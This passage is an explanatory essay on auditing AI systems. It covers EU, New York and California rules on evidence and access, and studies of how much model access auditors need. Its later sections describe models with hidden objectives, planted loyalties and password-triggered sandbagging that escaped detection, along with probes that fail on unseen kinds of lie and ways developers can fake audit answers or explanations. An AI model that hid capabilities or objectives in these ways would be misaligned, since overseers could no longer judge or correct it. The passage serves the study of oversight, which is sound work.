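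The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the woman it profiled to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. In the judgment, published on BAILII, the Court suggested telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirms that the information the company gave her differed from the actual profiling, the company must also explain the difference.

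Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes requested information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the requester may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

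So a company can't make the final decision about its own secrets, but the person affected may still never see them, in which case she has to trust the authority to test the evidence properly. The Court didn't specify a form of production. An authority would need more than a written description to check whether a credit score was right, because it would otherwise be relying on the company whose first answer appeared to contradict the result. It could recalculate the score if it had the customer's data, the scoring rule and the weight given to each factor.

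In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that this reasoning should also apply to AI developers. A developer that claimed secrecy would have to support the claim with evidence. An authority would then decide, give reasons that a court could review, and keep disclosure as full as possible. They are particularly concerned about the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The Commission's template relies on narrative descriptions and identifies few individual datasets, so copyright holders may be unable to use the summaries to enforce their rights.

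Their criticism of the template is convincing. Authors and newspapers needed a court order and months to search OpenAI's data for their works, and a narrative summary wouldn't have replaced any of that. The legal analogy is weaker. The customer in the Austrian case had a personal right of access to information about a decision that affected her, whereas Article 53 gives the public only a summary. The EU courts might apply the same procedure to developers' secrecy claims, but the judgment doesn't oblige them to.

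### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties fall on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers AI mainly through the systems these services use to recommend, rank and moderate content. Article 40 lets the Commission and the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, request the data they need to check compliance. They can also ask a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

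Article 40 also gives vetted researchers access to platforms' internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the platforms' measures against them. Researchers apply to a coordinator and must show that they are affiliated with a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data they request. They must also publish their results free of charge. If an application succeeds, the coordinator of the country where the platform is based sends the platform a reasoned request for the data, so the platform doesn't choose who sees it.

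A delegated act, which sets out the Commission's more detailed rules, has applied since October 2025. It requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data that researchers can request, since outsiders can't ask for a field they don't know exists. The coordinator also decides how the researcher gets access. For sensitive data, this can mean a secure processing environment, where approved people can analyse the data but can't freely copy them. This is similar to the OpenAI sandbox, except that a public authority sets the terms before the work begins.

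Platforms can ask the coordinator to amend a request within 15 days if they don't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. They must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. This is better than letting platforms refuse, because it shifts the discussion to the form of access.

Researchers also have a simpler right to data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to give the companies that independently audit them access to all relevant data and premises, and to answer their questions. The platforms choose and pay these auditors but can't limit an audit to the documents they would like to show.

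### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, specifies a calculation for bias audits. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. The auditor must be independent of the tool's use, development and distribution. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

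For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of people the tool moves forward, and an impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The city's rules require these figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

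Suppose an employer's tool screens 1,200 applicants, 200 of whom didn't state their sex:

| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 150 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 72 | 18% | 0.72 |
| Not stated | 200 | 53 | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The law sets no pass mark. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.80, such as 0.72, is a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose that the 200 others were 100 men, 25 of whom moved forward, and 100 women, 28 of whom did. The full selection rates would be 25% for men (175 out of 700) and 20% for women (100 out of 500), and the ratio would rise to exactly 0.80. The city requires the summary to state how many people were left out for this reason, but that number doesn't show whether including them would raise or lower the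 ratio.

Anyone can recompute the impact ratio from the published counts, even on a static page, without seeing the vendor's source code. Checking the counts requires the applicant records, and the law doesn't specify the form in which an auditor receives them. An auditor who gets only a table of totals can do little more than recompute the ratio. With the native records, she could also find duplicates, applicants removed before the count, or people the tool rejected and a recruiter later added back. Neither form would show whether the tool picked the best candidates, because an impact ratio doesn't measure qualifications.

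The larger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer that believes a recruiter makes the real decision may publish nothing, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to dispute this. A New York State Comptroller audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

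### California and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The published material must cover the use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require developers to hire evaluators or give them access.

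Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which lets a later investigator compare what the company published with what it knew. Until then, the public has the company's attestation, which carries some legal force because the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including false statements.

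Two other California bills from 2025 concerned auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain protection in some lawsuits. That could give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but the value of a certificate would depend on the evidence each body demanded. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. Enrolment could help exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't give good ones access to developers' logs.

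At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. The promise to appoint an external auditor also leaves open whether the auditor will get a summary, the native logs or the model, so the companies' contracts with their auditors matter more than the accord.

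### Naming a form of access or leaving it to the parties

Under the AI Act's rules on evaluations and Article 40 of the DSA, the public authority decides what form the evidence or access takes. A developer can object to a particular demand, but it can't satisfy the authority with a PDF if the decision specifies a live model. Under Local Law 144 and the accord, the form is set by a contract between the auditor and the company, and the company is often also the one paying. The Code of Practice falls between these approaches, since it gives examples of deep access but leaves the first judgement to the developer.

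Leaving the form of data production open has some advantages. Lawmakers can't predict which methods auditors will need in five years, and a rule that required today's log format would soon be out of date. An auditor of a hiring tool may need only a good database export, and full access to the model would add cost and risk for little benefit. The parties can adapt a contract to the claim being tested more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

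The auditor usually has the weaker position in those negotiations because she wants the contract, doesn't know what records exist, and can be replaced by someone who asks for less. A law can correct this without prescribing software by setting a minimum that the parties can't waive. For a test result like the 0.4%, that minimum could be the native log, including errors and retries, and enough access to rerun a sample on the tested snapshot. Local Law 144 could add a requirement for applicant-level records in the same way.

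Specific powers are useless if the authority lacks the staff to exercise them, and the Commission has had its model evaluation powers only since August 2026. Private evaluators can copy the most useful terms of the implementing regulation into their own contracts without waiting to see how the Commission uses those powers. These terms include access equal to an employee's, a minimum throughput, no logging of the test prompts, and a rule that treats an unusable file as not delivered.

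## How much model access does each kind of claim need?

The EU's implementing regulation lets the Commission demand a model's weights but does not specify which evaluations need them. Researchers have long disagreed about this, relying mostly on examples, but they now also have measurements. A November 2026 study varied how much an auditor could see and do, and recorded how well the audit went. In other experiments, one team hid a secret in a model and another team tried to find it.

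### The dispute over queries

A language model accepts so many prompts that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. Casper and colleagues argue that she therefore has to guess which prompts matter, and that such testing has proved unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). An auditor who can only query the finished product also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it.

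An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for wording that makes the model misbehave. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of. She can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. In studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety measures. By repeating this, she learns what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do.

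Queries are weakest when the developer claims that a model lacks some fault, such as adjusting its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which the model doesn't do this. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting to the user's politics, because its activations don't appear to encode them. This is better evidence than examples alone, but a weak classifier would also fail, so the auditor has to show that the one she used is strong enough.

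*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* sets query access as a general minimum, while Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, match the access to the method. They list red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the methods that need only queries, whereas using gradients to look for backdoors and checking how fine-tuning affects safety both need some internal values. They also compare black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. That is unfair to good black-box tests, since an auditor who marks 10,000 answers isn't relying on the model's description of itself.

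Even queries carry some risk for the developer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people with only API access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted its training data or used its answers to train another model. Any paying customer can attempt the same, so this is a poor reason to refuse an auditor ordinary queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from token probabilities, so developers have more reason to be careful about sharing those.

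### Measuring what access, queries and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues studied how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or computing power. They chose an audit task with known answers and trained a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor, to give the right answer from whatever information it received. They then tested the probe on cases it had not seen.

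They repeated this for many combinations of model access, number of queries and probe size, running each combination 64 times with different random choices. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good results. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could use extra queries to make up for limited access. "Compute" in the study means only the number of parameters in the probe, not the computation needed to run the model under test.

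| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
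| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool moves 25% of men and 18% of women forward, the gap is 7 percentage points. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps. They scored each probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps.

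More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees those.

A real auditor wouldn't even need a probe. She could query the tool about *n* men and *n* women and subtract one selection rate from the other. The standard error of her estimate would be:

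√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With rates of 25% and 18% and 50 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±16 points, far too wide to detect a 7-point gap. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 3,200 people in each group, so she should negotiate for a high query limit rather than access to the tool's internals. The study probably overstates her need for computing power, because subtracting two averages takes almost none.

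#### Substituted answers

In the second experiment, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different input. To make this hard to detect, the researchers matched each query with the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

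The AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. A bare "yes" looks plausible for almost any input, so the prediction alone gives the probe nothing to check. Averaged over query limits and probe sizes, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with every layer, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, which means the probe ranked the pair wrongly about three times in ten. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

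The result matters for any audit in which the developer passes on the answers, because an auditor who sees only final outputs can't detect a careful substitution from them and needs other defences.

#### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and false replies from open-weight models. In the training examples, the user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

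The hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts helped most when the probe couldn't see any hidden layer:

| Transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internals did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. The need for internals also varied by model. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma would be too lax for Mistral's model.

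A lie-detection probe with an AUROC of 0.90 is less useful to an auditor when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest replies. If 40 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would flag 36 of them along with 996 honest replies, and an auditor would have to read all 1,032 to find the 36 lies.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new kinds included denying knowledge because the user has stated a harmful purpose, and picking a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. On the second kind, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance, and giving them more internals lowered the score. More training transcripts often lowered scores too, perhaps because the probes learned the quirks of instructed lying.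 An auditor who trains a lie detector on one kind of lie shouldn't present a clean result as evidence that a model is honest in general.

### From small classifiers to frontier models

The classifiers in the first two tasks each took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, more than 200 times as many, and nobody can audit a frontier model with a network 200 times its size. Specific results, such as 0.69 for substituted answers or diminishing returns after 100 queries, are unlikely to hold for a large language model.

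The reasons behind the results don't depend on model size. An auditor can estimate an average of outputs from the outputs alone, whether the model has 900 parameters or a trillion. A one-word answer that would be plausible for many inputs gives little evidence of which input produced it. A long answer gives more, so substitution is probably easier to spot in a chatbot than in a credit-scoring tool.

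The lie-detection results are more relevant because they come from real language models. But the largest model had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers could extract every hidden layer because the weights were open. They also had thousands of replies already labelled as honest or false. An auditor of a closed model would have to produce her own labelled lies, probably by instructing the model to deceive, and the transfer results suggest that a probe trained on those lies may miss other kinds.

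Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes negotiate with developers for extra queries or computing power in place of access that the developer won't give. Charnock and colleagues had written in January that different kinds of access do not appear to substitute for one another, because a backdoor is very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator has the full dataset. The evidence supports such trades only for some claims. In a fairness audit, a developer can make up for withholding a model's internals by allowing more queries, but in the substitution experiment no number of queries helped a probe that saw only predictions.

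### Auditing games

The probes' task was easier than that of many auditors, because the designers had specified what the probes should detect. In an auditing game, a "red" team plants a problem in a model and a "blue" team tries to find it. Since the red team knows what the problem is, researchers can tell whether the blue team's methods worked.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the model learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The red team also trained it not to reveal this. Several blue teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues write that a successful team had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access.

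The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so white-box access alone may not explain the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. A game in which one team had only the data and another only the weights would show which mattered more. Until someone runs it, an auditor looking for a hidden objective has good reason to ask first for searchable training data, which a developer can provide without sharing the weights.

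#### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess it in two ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per audit, and an audit succeeded if any guess was correct.

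With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. In raw text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the usual chat format. This method gave the agent its best result, 58.0%, when a second AI model supplied a varied batch of openings. Prefilling, which forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor chooses, reached 51.6% with the same kind of help. Without the second model's help, neither method did better than ordinary chat.

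Tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned it from example conversations. Steering the activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

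This is evidence against assuming that an auditor with more access will find more, but it doesn't prove that access to internals is useless. The agent sometimes didn't use a tool or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, and human specialists might use the same tools better. "Black-box" access here also includes raw completion and prefilling, which customers using a chat app don't usually get, so an evaluator's contract should list both explicitly.

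#### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging is a harder problem, because a sandbagging model can look just like a weak one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic had a red team prepare five models. Two of them performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the blue team.

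The three or four members of the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. Detectors that read the activations did better than black-box methods, and one correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model, but the models' odd habits also set off false alarms.

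The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer to a test question did bring both sandbagging models up to their full ability, but some honest models improved too, so improvement didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging.

An auditor who wants to know what a model can do at its best doesn't need to know whether it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). If a developer claims that its model can't help with a dangerous task, she can fine-tune the model on a few correct examples and test it again. For this kind of claim, permission to fine-tune the model looks more useful than access to its activations. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own, and that one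 blue team and ten models (including five from a trial game) are too few to estimate detection rates.

### Access Levels and RUSI's tiers

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines model access, time and information about the model, and includes everything in the level before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
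| Model | Queries, chains of thought, versions from different points in training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and settings | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts |
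| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The paper describes Level 2 as "clearly within reach" of leading developers. It also reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

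The sandbagging game supports requiring Level 2 access for claims that a model lacks a capability, since Level 2 is the first to include fine-tuning. The levels fit other claims less well. Level 1 could be enough for a fairness audit if the auditor can send thousands of queries, but none of the three lists includes a query allowance. An auditor with Level 3 access could still face a rate limit too low to estimate a 0.4% rate.

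RUSI adopts the same three levels in its May 2026 report, which Google supported, and divides access into seven types:

- the model's outputs;
- reading its internals;
- changing its internals;
- its configuration;
- training and evaluation data;
- the tools and software around it;
- the computing infrastructure.

RUSI defines the levels separately for each type of access, so an evaluator could have Level 3 access to training data and Level 1 access to everything else. This is more useful than a single level for the whole audit.

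The two schemes define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put raw chains of thought and the system prompt in Level 1, while RUSI puts both in Level 2. RUSI's Level 3 includes the weights, which Charnock and colleagues leave out. A developer that promises "Level 1 access" could therefore withhold raw chains of thought and still meet RUSI's definition. RUSI also avoids defining "sufficient" access and focuses on security risks. Until the definitions settle, contracts should list the items the auditor can access instead of relying on a level number.

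### Days or weeks before a release

Evaluators also need time to use their access. The Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. Many developers disclose nothing, so these examples may not be typical:

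| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

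None of these evaluations took 20 business days. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. In the sandbagging game, the blue team got four models wrong even though each member had at least 40 hours for the first phase alone, plus preparation time.

Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed, according to Charnock and colleagues. They suggest deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. For instance, token probabilities let an evaluator get a precise estimate from fewer samples. Longer evaluations have a drawback too, since the model may change during the 20 days and the evaluator may test a version that the developer never releases. A shorter follow-up test on the final snapshot would address this without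 delaying the launch by another month.

### Claims that queries alone can settle

An auditor needs only queries, not activations, to test a claim about how often a model does something on a stated set of prompts, as long as she can reach the right version. For the 0.4% claim, she could rerun 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, chosen at random, and reject the claim if she gets 9 or more harmful answers. If the claim is true, she should expect about 4, and the chance of getting 9 or more is about 2%. If the true rate is 1.25%, she should expect 12 or 13, and would get 9 or more about seven times in eight.

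An auditor who queries a model can often find the one counterexample needed to refute a claim that the model never does something, but she can't prove the claim this way. If she sends *n* prompts and gets no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean answers, that limit is 0.03%, or up to 300 harmful answers a day for a product that receives a million similar prompts a day. The limit applies only to prompts like the ones she sent.

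Testing a model with a sample of queries doesn't cover attempts to break its safeguards, or backdoors. A model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular password of eight lower-case letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such passwords, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take 89 years. An auditor with access to gradients or training data might find the password sooner. Claims that a model lacks hidden triggers or objectives therefore need more than query access, and even auditors with full access have sometimes failed to find what a red team planted.

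Capability claims need an intermediate level of access. Queries can show that a model is able to do something, because a correct answer to a hard question is rarely an accident. To show that it can't, an auditor needs at least a version without safety training, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability, and preferably the right to fine-tune it.

Some claims concern how the company tested the model. Even an auditor with access to every weight and activation would need the logs of every run to tell whether the company ran its test five times and published the best result.

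## How can an auditor tell that the produced data are complete and genuine?

A native log of every run would show whether the developer in the invented case ran its test five times, but only if the log really does include every run. An auditor can recount a file without a mistake and still get the wrong result, because the developer left something out or changed it before she received it. Native data can mislead her in several ways:

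- The file lacks some records, such as the 400 failed prompts or four of the five runs.
- Every record is real, but the developer picked the ones that make it look good.
- The auditor's queries go to a different model from the one customers use.
- The model is the right one, but the developer changes some answers before they reach the auditor.
- An explanation of the model's decisions describes a fairer method than the one the model uses.

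Missing records aren't always a sign of dishonesty. Facebook left about half of its US users out of a dataset for outside researchers, apparently by accident, and nobody noticed for a year and a half.

### Facebook's missing users

Facebook supplied the dataset through Social Science One, a research consortium. In an addendum to a 2021 study, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) describe a table of 10 trillion cells. It covered every link shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017 and gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by features such as country, age, gender and political identity.

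Facebook had said the data it gave misinformation researchers covered all its US users. The data covered only users who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook said its data on other countries did not appear to be wrong.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he compared the dataset with a report on widely viewed posts that Facebook had published in August 2021 and the results didn't match, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. Facebook blamed a "technical error" and apologised to researchers by email and on a call with 47 people. One of them, Megan Squire, said that every project represented on the call was at risk and that some were ruined. In *Facebook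 accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021), researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were in danger.

Gary King, who co-chaired Social Science One, said that dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020, and that nobody could work out the damage until Facebook supplied a corrected version, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Allen and colleagues had published their study only weeks before the announcement. They had argued that the dataset exaggerated how much fake news people read, because fake stories are more likely than others to pass the 100-share threshold. They reran the analysis on the corrected data and compared it with a representative sample from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company:

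| Clicks on Facebook, December 2018 | Original dataset | Corrected dataset | Nielsen, same links only | Nielsen, all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 10% | 7% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Other news | 38% | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Not news | 52% | 57% | 55% | 74% |

The main finding survived, although the exaggeration fell from four times to three. The correction also explained why the original dataset had shown 10% fake news when Nielsen's figures for the same links showed 7%. Before the correction, other differences, such as phone versus desktop use, had seemed a possible cause. An auditor who finds an unexplained gap like this should ask the data's producer about it before settling on her own explanation.

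Facebook's error seems more likely to have been accidental than deliberate, because it overstated clicks on fake news and so made the company look worse. One researcher, though, apparently suspected Facebook of deliberately undermining the research.

The error was hard to find because researchers received totals for each link and couldn't check whether a particular person's clicks were included. A count of the US users behind the totals would probably have exposed the gap immediately.

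### Samples and answers chosen for the auditor

A company can also mislead an auditor using only genuine records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies audits in which the audited company supplies the subset of records that the auditor tests. The invented employer's tool moved forward 150 of 600 men and 72 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.72. If the employer handed over records for 200 men, 40 of whom had moved forward, and 200 women, 36 of whom had, the rates would be 20% and 18% and the ratio would be 0.90. All 400 records would be genuine and in their native format.

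A company can use an auditor's own searches to choose what she sees. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of the ads on its platforms to test how well the company was dealing with scams. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Internal documents described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". One memo reported finding no scam ads on the last four days of the effort.

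Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company also removed the ads from its platforms. He has a point, since the search results were accurate, but regulators could no longer learn much from them about scam ads that used other words.

When an auditor queries a model, the developer can change some of the answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few changes the developer needs to pass. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, half about men and half about women, and the gap between the two selection rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Each changed answer moves the gap by 1/200, or half a point, so two changes are enough. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment on substituted answers, detecting the manipulation depended on access to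 the model.

### The bouncer problem

Explanations are even easier to fake. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a company that explains its model's decisions to a club bouncer. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but tells one of them that the problem is his white shoes. The man knows he is wearing white shoes, but he can't see whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears them.

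A company can automate the lie:

1. It makes the decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as age.
2. It builds a second model that ignores age but gives the same decision for this one person.
3. It explains the second model.

The second model is easy to find because, for any one person, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden feature give the required answer. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore prove that nobody can detect the lie from a single decision and its explanation.

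Two decisions can be enough to prove that a model discriminates. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a club admits a 49-year-old in disguise and turns away a 62-year-old in the same disguise, giving the disguise as the reason. The two people differ only in age, so age must have affected the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that a model has at least one such pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature. Ruling out discrimination would mean testing every possible input.

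To see how hard the pairs are to find, they trained neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They then swapped each test customer's forbidden features with those of the others and counted how often the decision changed. Swapping all four features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculated that an outsider would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding one where the decision changes. By the usual formula, those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and 99% takes about 107 and 1,704.

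An auditor with API access can send 2,555 pairs in an afternoon, unless the developer limits her queries. A rejected customer can't do this, but customers can compare their explanations. A rejected customer in Austria had a similar clue, because Dun & Bradstreet's explanation suggested that she was creditworthy.

### Fairwashing

A company can also give an auditor a false explanation of the whole model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program, LaundryML, that imitates an unfair model with a short list of if-then rules. It searches for lists that minimise:

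(1 − *β*) × disagreement with the model + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

A higher *β* makes the rules look fairer but disagree more with the real model. The program produces many lists of rules, and the company can choose the most convenient one. On US census data and records of offenders in Florida, the program found rules that closely matched the original model but were considerably less unfair.

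An invented case shows why this works. A model approves 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A rule list that approves 225 of the men and 200 of the women has a gap of 5 points, yet it can agree with the model on 925 of the 1,000 decisions. A company could truthfully call the list 92.5% accurate. An auditor who looked at the other 75 decisions would see that in 50 of them the rules approved a woman the model had rejected.

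Testing a company's explanatory rules on new people may not reveal that the rules are misleading. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such rules can also rationalise a model's decisions about people outside the group the company built them for. An auditor should therefore measure the gap between groups in the model's own decisions and treat the explanation as a claim to be tested.

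### What repeated queries can guarantee

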